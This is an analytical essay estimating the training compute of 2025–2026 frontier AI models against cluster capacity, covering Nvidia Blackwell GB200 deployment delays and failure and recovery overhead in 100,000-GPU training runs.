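Some outsiders give a figure of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which counts only pretraining. Figures near 10²⁷ assume equal FLOP and the higher estimate for Grok 3. The highest total is unlikely given Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours. To reach 9.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, each H100 would have had to run at 105% of its BF16 peak, which is impossible, or 52% of its FP8 peak, which is far above the usual range and hardest to achieve in the kind of training this total assumes. A total between 3.5 and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP seems most plausible, and 5 × 10²⁶ is a reasonable central value.

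### Meta and Microsoft

Meta disclosed much more about Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which it announced in April 2025 while still training it. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, and Meta said the Llama 4 training data contained more than 30 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI calls the estimate preliminary because the model was unfinished. Meta did not release Behemoth in 2025.

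Meta also said that it pretrained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs in FP8, at 390 × 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU. From this one can work out how long the pretraining took:

1. The 32,000 GPUs together sustained 1.25 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
2. At that speed, 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP take 4.2 million seconds, or about 48 days.

At the same speed per GPU, all 129,000 H100s in the Llama 4 cluster would have finished the Behemoth run in 12 days. Behemoth used a quarter of them for about half of a 100-day period, or about an eighth of the compute the cluster could have delivered in that time. The speed per GPU was not impressive. Each GPU ran at 390 × 10¹² FLOP/s, 20% of its FP8 peak, which is about what it would have reached in BF16 at Patel and Nishball's 40% utilization.

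The Llama 4 models that Meta did release are far smaller. Scout and Maverick each have 17 billion active parameters, and Meta reported about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. Training therefore took about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Scout and 2.2 × 10²⁴ for Maverick, roughly a tenth and a twentieth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, released the previous summer. Meta also used Behemoth as a "teacher" for Maverick, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines* that computation would not count towards Maverick's total. Even with Behemoth added in full, the three models come to about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could perform in 17 days in BF16 at 40% utilization.

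In August 2025 Microsoft released MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained entirely in-house, and said it had used about 15,000 H100s for pretraining and post-training. It did not give the duration, the number of parameters or the number of tokens. A 100-day run in BF16 at 40% utilization would have taken 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 60-day run at 30% would have taken 2.3 × 10²⁵. These are only guesses at the scale of the run, and using FP8 would raise either total.

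MAI-1-preview used only a small part of Microsoft's hardware. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 H100-generation GPUs in 2024 alone, about 32 times as many as the model used. Most of those chips were spread across many sites or served OpenAI and other cloud customers, so a single campus is a fairer comparison. The Goodyear campus had about 58,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025, almost four times as many as the model used.

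### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without publishing its parameter or chip counts. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure it labels "low-precision" and groups with its estimates based on benchmark scores. The largest model in the published test of that method was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the GPT-4.5 estimate is beyond the range Epoch AI could check. If the estimate is off by up to a factor of five, the true value is between 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

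Two pieces of evidence suggest a figure in the upper part of that range. When GPT-4.5 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left the company a year earlier, wrote that each step of 0.5 in the version number stood for roughly ten times as much pretraining. That would put GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times GPT-4. Epoch AI's note on Claude Opus 4 also describes GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 as "next-generation" models of comparable scale, which is hard to reconcile with the sevenfold difference between them on the same list. Karpathy's rule is informal, and the 6.4 × 10²⁵ figure comes from a method with a known error, so it seems best to report both numbers.

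The training compute of GPT-5, released in August 2025, is even harder to estimate because it is a reasoning model and the benchmark method does not apply. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. This gives an upper limit of 6.4 × 10²⁵ or 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on which figure for GPT-4.5 is right, but no central estimate.

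### What companies disclosed in 2026

Some of the outside estimates can now be compared with statements from the developers. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to OpenAI's proposal that developers use loss to agree on limits to AI progress. It also included a statement about training computation. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, summarizes that statement as saying that Anthropic's frontier models for the most part used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that "in many cases they used considerably less."

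The statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Vladimir Nesov, a forum member who has published many estimates of training runs, quotes this wording in a reply to backslashN. Anthropic did not list any exceptions, but Nesov thinks they include Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models, and probably Opus 5.5.

According to backslashN, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, clarified that the 10²⁶ figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. This had been unclear because loss concerns only pretraining. Including reinforcement learning makes it a strong statement, since reinforcement learning had grown a great deal since 2024. The statement does not show whether the operations were 8-bit or 16-bit.

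Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed from Anthropic's prices, probable profit margins and available hardware that the initial training of the earlier Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in FP8, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. That figure was too high by a factor of at least three for any model that the statement covers. Nesov then accepted that some Opus models were below 10²⁶ FLOP, and cut the hardware estimate to about 25,000 H100s and the active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 may also be too high, but that model came out in 2025, so the statement does not test it directly.

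Estimates that assume a company fully used its hardware are even more exposed to this error. For example, *my picture of the present in ai* puts Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Spud (a code name) at about 10²⁷ FLOP each. It assumes 300 megawatts of capacity for the run, enough for about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and three months of FP8 training at 40% utilization. The result, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is a ceiling for a cluster of that size. Nesov's working figure in December for the related Fable 5.0 was 3 × 10²⁶ in BF16. Anthropic has confirmed neither number.

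Before the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company had for the first time used more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining, at its Stargate site in Texas. Lü (2026), *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, reports his remarks in the Chinese business outlet Yicai and calls Astra OpenAI's largest training project to date. Clark's statement implies that no earlier OpenAI model, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, was pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs.

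The New York Times published a figure for Astra on October 15, 2026, in *What Are Data Centers Doing? A Mind-Boggling Amount of Math*. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, the article gave 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10²⁷) for Astra, about fifty million times as many. Multiplying the GPT-1 figure by fifty million gives 9 × 10²⁶. Parekh attributes the newspaper's numbers to Epoch AI's estimates, so they are not an OpenAI disclosure.

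The estimate is at least physically plausible. If the 100,000 GPUs were GB200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, they could deliver 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days in BF16 at 40% utilization, or 1.5 × 10²⁷ in FP8 at 35%. But anyone who knew the chip count would probably have used it to make the estimate, so the match is not independent confirmation.

If Astra did take 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it replaced Grok 4 as the largest known run, but it was only 1.8 times as large after 14 months. At the long-run trend of fivefold growth a year, it would have been about 6.5 times as large. Meanwhile, the largest known site, New Carlisle in Indiana, had grown to about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs, according to Epoch AI's figures from September 2026. In 100 days it could deliver 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilization, more than two and a half times the estimate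 for Astra.

Nesov earlier expected Anthropic's next big pretraining run, in 2027, to use 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in FP8, but now expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in BF16. A run of that size would be a record, though well within what New Carlisle could already deliver.

### Runs compared with dated ceilings

The next table divides each run's estimated computation by the 100-day ceiling of a cluster its developer was using, based on the cluster's size closest to the time of training. As before, the ceiling assumes 40% utilization for BF16 and 35% for FP8. A result above 100% means the run lasted longer than 100 days, achieved higher utilization than assumed, used more than one site, or took less computation than estimated.

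| Model | Estimated FLOP | Cluster, date and H100-equivalents | Share of BF16 ceiling | Share of FP8 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3–4.6 × 10²⁶ | Colossus 1, September 2024: 100,000 | 88–135% | 50–77% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Colossus 1, February 2025: 200,000 | 73% | 42% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | Llama 4 cluster, October 2024: 129,000 | 12% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | Llama 4 cluster, October 2024: 129,000 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
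| GPT-4.5 | 0.64–2.1 × 10²⁶ | Goodyear, January 2025: 58,000 | 32–106% | 18–61% |
| GPT-5 | below 0.64–2.1 × 10²⁶ | Project Osmium, March 2025: 156,000 | below 12–39% | below 7–22% |
| MAI-1-preview | up to 5.1 × 10²⁵ in BF16 | Goodyear, January 2025: 58,000 | up to 26% | up to 26% (if the run also used FP8) |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | up to 10²⁶ | New Carlisle, December 2025: 470,000 | up to 6% | up to 4% |
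| GPT-6 Astra | 9 × 10²⁶ | Stargate Abilene, December 2025: 250,000 | 105% | 60% |

The gap is smallest at xAI. Grok 3 took about as much computation as 100,000 H100s could have delivered in the time available. Grok 4's shortfall is within the estimate's margin of error if xAI trained in BF16, but if it trained in FP8, Grok 4 used rather less than half of what the cluster could have delivered. The Grok 4 row may also overstate how much of the larger cluster xAI used. If xAI built the model on Grok 3's pretraining, as the launch slide suggested, much of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was done before February 2025, when the cluster had 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 differ by only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% of what 200,000 H100s could deliver in 100 days. Reinforcement learning could have kept the chips busy for much more than 6% of that time, because it gets so few FLOP out of each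 hour.

Meta has the largest gap that outsiders can establish with any confidence. The BF16 ceiling was more than eight times the compute Behemoth used, based on the parameters, tokens, chip count and speed that Meta reported. For the models Meta released, the factor is over 100. Microsoft's gap is almost fourfold by chip count, but OpenAI was probably using Goodyear too, and Microsoft may never have had the whole site available for its own model.

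The size of OpenAI's gap for GPT-4.5 in 2025 depends on which estimate of the model's training computation is correct. The lower estimate is about a third of Goodyear's BF16 ceiling, and the higher one is equal to it. OpenAI has said that it pretrained the model across several data centers, so a total above one site's ceiling is possible. GPT-5 shows a clear gap under either estimate, because OpenAI's largest site had almost tripled in size while the model's training computation probably fell. That gap could be as small as a factor of 2.6 or well over eight. Part of it may be capacity that OpenAI could not have used for a single run, because Project Osmium had a mixture of old and new chips.

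By 2026 the gap had nearly closed for OpenAI's largest model, while most of Anthropic's models used a few percent of the compute that its largest site, New Carlisle, could deliver. Anthropic also has chips elsewhere, so its models used an even smaller share of its total compute.

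## Why Blackwell chips added little to training before late 2025

GPT-6 Astra, the model that nearly closed OpenAI's gap in 2026, was trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia had announced Blackwell in March 2024, two and a half years before Astra came out. By the second half of 2025, Blackwell chips made up much of the new capacity at xAI's, OpenAI's and Microsoft's sites. But as late as August 2025, nobody had completed a large training run on the main Blackwell product, the GB200 NVL72 rack.

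### From the announcement to working racks

Nvidia planned several versions of the chip. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, expected the B100 to ship first, because it fitted the server design already used for the H100, and the faster B200 to follow soon after. In another version, the GB200 NVL72, liquid cooling let the GPUs run at their full speed, 2.5 times that of an H100, but customers had to install new racks, power supplies and cooling pipes.

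The first setback was in the chip's design. In August 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that flaws would delay Blackwell for Meta, Google and Microsoft. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Blackwell AI GPUs delayed* repeated the report. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed a flaw in October. He told Reuters that the chip worked but the yield (the share of usable chips from the factory) was low, and that this was "100% Nvidia's fault", according to The Verge's *"We had a design flaw in Blackwell," admits Nvidia CEO* (2024). Nvidia had fixed the flaw by then and still expected the first shipments in the last quarter of 2024.

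In November 2024, customers worried that Blackwell chips overheated in racks of up to 72, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's upcoming Blackwell GPUs overheat in server racks* (2024). The first shipments overheated and had faulty connections between chips, three people at suppliers and two customers told The Information for *Nvidia's Top Customers Face Delays From Glitchy AI Chip Racks*. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft cut their orders and went back to the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell AI servers* put mass production of the GB200 as late as the second or third quarter of 2025.

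Nearly all of these accounts trace back to The Information's anonymous sources, so their repetition by other outlets adds little evidence. The dates when racks started running are better evidence. OpenAI said in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (July 22, 2025) that the first GB200 racks had reached Abilene in June and that it had recently begun "early training and inference workloads" there. Ontiveros and colleagues reported that xAI had about 30,000 GB200 GPUs working at Colossus 1 by September 2025, and a jump in Epoch AI's capacity figures for the site suggests that they were there by July. A post by Musk showed racks in place at Colossus 2 in July, though they may not have been running.

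| Company | First GB200 racks | Larger deployment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2025, Abilene | About 100,000 GPUs at Abilene by December 2025 |
| xAI | Probably July 2025, Colossus 1 | About 100,000 GPUs in Memphis by October 2025 |
| Microsoft | By September 2025, Goodyear, if SemiAnalysis is right about the chip type | Fairwater Atlanta, October 2025 |
| Meta | During 2025, month unclear | Unclear |

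The xAI figure for October comes from Deep News' *NVIDIA Overcomes Deployment Hurdles with Key Clients for Blackwell AI Chips*, which retells a longer investigation published in February 2026, The Information's *How Nvidia and Big Customers Finally Conquered Blackwell "Challenges"*. In the original, two Nvidia employees and one Meta employee said that OpenAI, Meta and their cloud providers had struggled to use the racks reliably for much of 2025. The three employees also said that customers had put earlier Nvidia chips to work within a few weeks of delivery.

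Oracle lost nearly $100 million on renting out Blackwell chips in the three months to August 2025, according to an internal document reported by Deep News. This was mainly because customers such as OpenAI did not start using and paying for the servers until some time after Oracle handed them over. OpenAI's infrastructure executive Sachin Katti said, however, that work with Nvidia was going exactly as planned and that OpenAI was fully using every Nvidia chip it had. He was speaking in early 2026, after most of the trouble was over.

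### Why the rack was hard to train on

Nvidia's *Hardware* manual describes a rack of 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, nine switch trays, and a backplane of passive copper cables connecting them. The rack connects 72 GPUs, while an H100 server connects only eight this way. The larger group is useful because the copper links are much faster than the networks that then connected separate servers. Patel and Nishball give 900 gigabytes per second in each direction for the links and 50 for the networks.

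This matters because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Engineers can split each layer's arithmetic among several GPUs (tensor parallelism), but the GPUs must then exchange results several times per layer. On H100s this works well for up to eight GPUs but slows down badly beyond that, because messages then have to leave the server. With 72 GPUs on one backplane, engineers can divide a layer, or the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model, among many more chips.

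The drawback is that one fault can put many more chips out of use. On any large cluster, a failed chip can halt the whole run because the chips work in step. With H100s, technicians can remove a single eight-GPU server and restart the run on a spare, but a fault in a GB200 rack's backplane can idle the entire rack. *Building for What's Next*, by CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out these systems, describes the same shift from losing one server to losing a whole rack. After a failure, engineers restart the run from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. According to Deep News, three people who had been through such failures estimated that a restart costs anywhere from thousands to millions of dollars.

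Finding the fault was also slow. Patel and Nishball (2025) wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that the copper backplane was still not very reliable even after long test periods, and that operators complained about poor tools for diagnosing it. They urged Nvidia to make manufacturers test the racks more strictly before customers received them. Staff at several cloud companies believed that Nvidia had shipped the product before finishing its hardware and software.

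Meta had a further complication because it built its own version of the 72-GPU system. At the Hot Chips conference, Arnold and Bowman (2025) presented Meta's design, Catalina, which spreads the GPUs over two racks and joins them with extra cables. Meta had to debug these extra connections, which other customers didn't have.

### What SemiAnalysis found in August 2025

On August 20, 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, Patel and Nishball reported that no one had yet done a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, and that not even the most advanced operators could yet do one. Developers were completing their largest runs only on H100s, H200s and Google's own chips. Patel and Nishball considered the rollout only slightly slower than those of earlier generations and were confident that the software would improve considerably by the end of the year.

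They also compared costs. For the largest cloud companies, an H100 server with its share of networking and storage cost about $250,000, or $31,000 for each of its eight GPUs. A GB200 rack cost $3.9 million, or $54,000 per GPU. After adding electricity and other running costs, they put the total cost of owning a GB200 GPU at about 1.6 times that of an H100.

A GB200 therefore has to train at least 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to be worth its price. Its peak speed is 2.5 times as high, so it breaks even at 64% of the H100's utilization. If H100s reach 40% utilization, GB200s need about 26%, plus enough to make up for any extra downtime. Early users could break even with performance well below normal, but not if racks stood idle for long.

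The benchmarks covered much smaller systems than the clusters discussed here. Nvidia's benchmarking team supplied the test scripts and ran them on the company's H100 cluster, training a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s and several sizes of Llama 3 on up to 2,304. The GB200 tests used two mixture-of-experts models, one from DeepSeek with 670 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 4 with 400 billion. None of the H100 tests used close to 100,000 chips, so they measured speed but not the reliability of a very large run.

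Software takes time to catch up with a new chip. The H100 had been in mass deployment for a year by January 2024, but between then and December, new versions of Nvidia's software still raised its utilization on the GPT-3 test from 34% to 54% in BF16 and from 29.5% to 39.5% in FP8. By August 2025, customers had had the GB200 for only a few months, so there was little reason to expect mature performance from it.

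### What the spare chips cost

Operators of GB200 racks are often advised to train on 64 of the 72 GPUs and keep the other eight, or two trays, as spares. If a tray fails, the run can continue on a spare tray in the same rack. It is unclear who first gave this advice, but analysts have adopted the 64-GPU figure. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) gives a formula for the cost of failures in which a fault affects 8 GPUs in an ordinary server and 64 in an NVL72.

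Keeping eight of a rack's 72 chips as spares sets aside 11% of the rack. Spreading the cost of the spares over the 64 working chips raises the GB200's cost per working chip from 1.6 to 1.8 times the H100's, and the utilization it needs to break even from 26% to 29%. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs about $5.4 billion at $3.9 million a rack, and about $600 million of that is for spares. A run that uses 100,000 GPUs at once needs 112,500 installed.

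Some of that capacity might have gone unused anyway, because engineers like to divide a model into a number of parts that is a power of two, such as 64 rather than 72. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* lists benchmark results from 2026 for runs on 8,192 and 5,120 GB200 GPUs. Both numbers are multiples of 64 but not of 72, though a company with perfectly reliable racks might have chosen the same numbers.

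Operators also keep whole servers in reserve, and experienced cloud companies told Nanos and colleagues that they set aside 2% to 6% of their machines. With both kinds of reserve, between 84% and 87% of the chips would be available to a run. The reserved chips need not sit idle, since CoreWeave fills spare capacity with small research jobs that it can interrupt. The loss is smaller than the uncertainty in the size of most sites. At Fairwater Atlanta, leaving out eight chips in every rack lowers the 100-day BF16 ceiling from about 1.26 × 10²⁷ to 1.12 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

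### The first models trained on GB200

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. Nvidia said that OpenAI had trained the gpt-oss models on H100s. If Patel and Nishball were right about the state of the new Blackwell racks, OpenAI can't have done GPT-5's main training on them, and the "early training" at Abilene in July must have been on a smaller scale.

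*Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), published on December 11, is the first launch announcement of a leading OpenAI model to mention the GB200. It lists H100s, H200s and GB200 racks in Microsoft's data centers as the basis of OpenAI's training infrastructure but doesn't give the share of each, so the GB200s may have done only part of the work. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published on February 5, makes the stronger claim that OpenAI designed this coding model for GB200 racks, trained it with them and served it on them. Nvidia added that OpenAI had trained it "entirely" on GB200s. That claim may still not cover all the pretraining, because OpenAI presents the model as an advance on GPT‑5.2 and its coding version and doesn't say whether it trained the new model from scratch.

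| Starting point | To GPT-5.2 | To GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First Blackwell shipments, last quarter of 2024 | 11 to 14 months | 13 to 16 months |
| First racks delivered to Abilene, June 2025 | About 6 months | About 8 months |
| First Abilene building fully operational, September 26, 2025 | 2.5 months | 4.3 months |

These times run to each model's release, so they include some weeks of testing after training ended. They also don't measure a single site, since OpenAI credited Microsoft's data centers for GPT-5.2 and did not name a location for GPT-5.3-Codex. xAI finished pretraining Grok 3 four months after it had 100,000 H100s running, and OpenAI's lag on GB200s was about as short when measured from a fully working building. Most of the delay came earlier, while Nvidia and its customers were getting the racks built, delivered and working.

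Larger runs came later. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Nvidia said that the two companies had brought the first cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs online and completed several large training runs on it. In an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Both statements can be true if the earlier runs each used 100,000 GPUs or fewer. Abilene alone had about 100,000 GPUs in December 2025, nine months before Astra's release.

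### How the hardware performed once it worked

By 2026 the GB200's speed advantage over the H100 clearly outweighed its higher price. In MLPerf, a set of industry tests that measure how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality, Nvidia reported that GB200 racks trained the largest model three times as fast as Hopper chips, with nearly twice the performance per dollar. This implies a cost ratio of a little over 1.5, close to Patel and Nishball's 1.6. The speedup also exceeds the 2.5-fold difference in peak speed, so it must partly reflect other things, such as faster links, better software or numbers with fewer bits.

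The next round of tests, MLPerf Training 6.0, included runs on as many as 8,192 Blackwell GPUs. Microsoft completed a version of the Llama 3.1 405B test on that many GB200s in 7.07 minutes. An improved rack, the GB300 NVL72, was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale. According to Deep News, Nvidia had improved the rack's cooling, materials and connectors, and a Meta employee said engineers found the new chips much easier to link together. Some customers, including OpenAI, changed their outstanding GB200 orders to the newer version. Nvidia credits Microsoft with building the first large GB300 production cluster, for OpenAI.

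None of these tests ran long enough to show much about reliability. Even at their full 8-bit peak, 8,192 GB200s perform about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP in seven minutes, less than 1/2,000 of the compute Meta used to train the original Llama 3.1 405B. The evidence for longer runs comes mainly from sellers. Nvidia says that the 100,000-GPU cluster set a new standard for reliability but gives no number, and CoreWeave advertises 99% uptime per rack. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 14 of its 1,389 racks out of service at any moment. OpenAI's completed runs are more convincing evidence than the sellers' statements that the racks had become usable.

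### How much the delay explains

The case for blaming Blackwell is strongest for runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A 100-day run of that size needs about 293,000 H100-equivalents in BF16 at 40% utilization. Before October 2025, none of xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft had a single site that large, and the sites that came closest in the following months relied on Blackwell. Even if the racks had worked perfectly from the first day, a 100-day run starting on October 1 would have ended in January 2026, and the model would have been released after testing that spring at the earliest.

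The number of H100s needed for a 10²⁷ FLOP run depends on the numerical precision. In FP8 at 35% utilization, 167,000 are enough, and Colossus 1 had about 200,000 Hopper chips from February 2025. xAI could therefore have passed 10²⁷ FLOP without Blackwell chips if it had given the whole site to one run. Grok 4 used about half that much compute. xAI also had about 100,000 GB200s running by October 2025, earlier than its rivals, but Epoch AI knew of no xAI model larger than Grok 4 by mid-2026. If late hardware had been the main obstacle, xAI should have been the first to get past it.

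The buildings to house the chips were also late. According to Epoch AI, workers were clearing land at the Abilene site at the end of May 2024, and the first building was nearly complete but still unfinished on June 28, 2025. Even if Nvidia had delivered chips faster, the site would have had nowhere to install them before that summer.

Companies could also buy Hopper chips instead, and several did. For the lifetime cost of 100,000 GB200s, a company could have had about 160,000 H100s, with 64% of the GB200s' total peak speed. The loss is similar where electricity is the limit. Patel and Nishball calculated that the GB200 delivers 47% more 16-bit FLOP/s per watt than the H100, and Epoch AI's figures for Goodyear, which include the rest of the equipment, suggest about 67%. Fairwater Atlanta's power supply could have run roughly 220,000 to 250,000 H100s. Its 100-day ceiling in BF16 would then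 have been about 7.6 to 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still well above the estimate for Grok 4.

The Blackwell delay explains very little about the smaller training runs of 2025. Meta pretrained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs when it had 129,000 H100s in one cluster. Microsoft used 15,000 H100s for MAI-1-preview. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, although its supply of older chips had not shrunk. Anthropic's largest site runs on Amazon's own chips, which Blackwell's problems did not affect, yet most of Anthropic's 2026 models still used only a few percent of the computation that site could deliver.

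The delay may have affected these runs indirectly, because a company that had planned to serve its users from new GB200 racks had to keep serving them from H100s that it could otherwise have used for training. That could have mattered at OpenAI, which had hundreds of millions of users and waited much of the year for working racks. It is less likely to explain Meta's runs, since Meta had already set up its H100 cluster for training Llama 4.

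## What failures and distance cost when 100,000 chips train together

Meta pretrained Behemoth on only about a quarter of the H100s in its Llama 4 cluster, and the Blackwell delay does not explain why. Measurements that Meta's engineers published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that failures may be one reason. The engineers estimate that a conventional run on about 100,000 GPUs would fail so often, and take so long to restart, that it would be idle more than half the time.

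### Why one failed chip stops the others

Most large pretraining runs are synchronous, meaning that all the chips work through the same step together:

1. Each group of GPUs processes its own share of the training data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. These proposed changes are the gradients.
2. The groups exchange their gradients over the network and add them up.
3. Every GPU applies the same total to its part of the model, and the next step begins.

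No GPU can move on until the total is complete, so a failed chip leaves all the others waiting and a slow one delays them. In a conventional recovery, engineers or their software stop the run, replace the failed server, load the last checkpoint into every GPU, and start again. NCCL, Nvidia's standard software for passing messages between GPUs, needs a full list of participants at the start, so replacing one server means reconnecting every GPU.

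Let T be the average time from one failure to the next, and R the time needed to recover. In each interval training advances for T − R, so:

effective training time = (T − R) ÷ T

A run that fails every 100 minutes and takes 10 minutes to recover has 90% effective training time.

Adding chips shortens T, the average time between failures. If each server fails r times a day on average and a run uses N servers, then T = 1 ÷ (N × r) days, so doubling the servers halves T. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) covers 11 months of jobs on two Meta clusters. Failures on the larger jobs followed this rule closely, up to about 4,000 GPUs. Figures for much larger runs are projections.

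R also tends to grow because more GPUs have to reconnect, so the lost share of time, R ÷ T, rises faster than the number of chips.

The formula leaves out work that the run has to repeat. After a restart, the GPUs redo every step since the last checkpoint, on average half a checkpoint interval. Patel and Nishball calculated that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs saving every 100 steps, at two seconds a step, could lose up to 229 GPU-days of work in one failure. They reported that most leading developers limit the loss to at most one step by copying the model's state from the memory of healthy GPUs, which takes about 1.6 seconds.

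### What Meta found at 32,000 and 100,000 GPUs

The most detailed public figures come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The paper first describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 95% to 97% effective training time and 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about nine interruptions a day, or one every two and a half hours. A loss of 3% to 5% is then roughly five to eight minutes per interruption. The model had two trillion parameters in total. It was probably Behemoth, which was about that size and used about as many GPUs, but the paper does not name the model.

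They counted 678 unexpected interruptions and put 78% of them down to hardware:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory (HBM) | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices (parts on the server's internal data links) | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU arithmetic | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating system faults | 39 | 5.8% |
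| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 20 | 2.9% |

Automated systems dealt with most of these interruptions. The hardest to trace came from silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error. It caused 37 interruptions, all from seven servers, and engineers needed between several hours and several days to find each cause. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values.

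For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues give a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes. That leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. The recovery has four main parts:

- **Finding a replacement.** This can take up to five minutes if the whole job goes back to the scheduling system. Keeping a few spare GPUs ready cuts most of that time.
- **Starting the network.** Opening all the connections took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, so the time grew almost twelvefold while the number of chips grew sixfold.
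- **Loading software and the checkpoint.** This did not grow much with scale.
- **The first training step.** It can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the software has to compile code and load data.

Tests of this size are so expensive that Salpekar and colleagues ran each only once, and some of the times vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025) explain in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* why network start-up time grows so fast. In the standard version of NCCL, every GPU has to contact a single coordinator, and at 100,000 GPUs the last one waits 100 seconds to connect. Beyond about 64,000 GPUs, the queue of requests overflows and some connections silently reset. Working out the network's layout also takes time, which grows with the square of the number of GPUs.

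Si and colleagues found that start-up on 96,000 GPUs took over four minutes with standard NCCL and that Meta's own version was up to 11 times as fast. An elevenfold speedup would cut four minutes to about 22 seconds, far less than the 200 seconds Salpekar and colleagues measured with Meta's customized software. The two figures may cover different things, since Si and colleagues timed the creation of the first communication group and Salpekar and colleagues timed all the connections.

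The 44% figure depends on two assumptions that bias it in opposite directions. One is that no work is repeated after a failure, though the repeated work could be considerable. Meta's new system saves a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. On that schedule, a conventional run that failed every 18 minutes would often crash before it had saved anything. If it saved every five minutes, it would still repeat 2.5 minutes of work per failure on average, and its effective time would be 31%.

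The figure also depends on counting recovery as part of the 18 minutes. If servers instead fail after an average of 18 minutes of actual training, each cycle lasts 28 minutes and effective time is 18 ÷ 28, or 64%. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a different way of surviving failures, uses a formula that likewise adds recovery time to training time.

### Checking the 18-minute figure

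Meta's large test used 98,304 GPUs, or 12,288 servers of eight. At the rate seen on 32,000 GPUs, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a run of that size would be interrupted 28 times a day, or once every 51 minutes. One failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, would require a higher rate of 6.5 per 1,000 servers.

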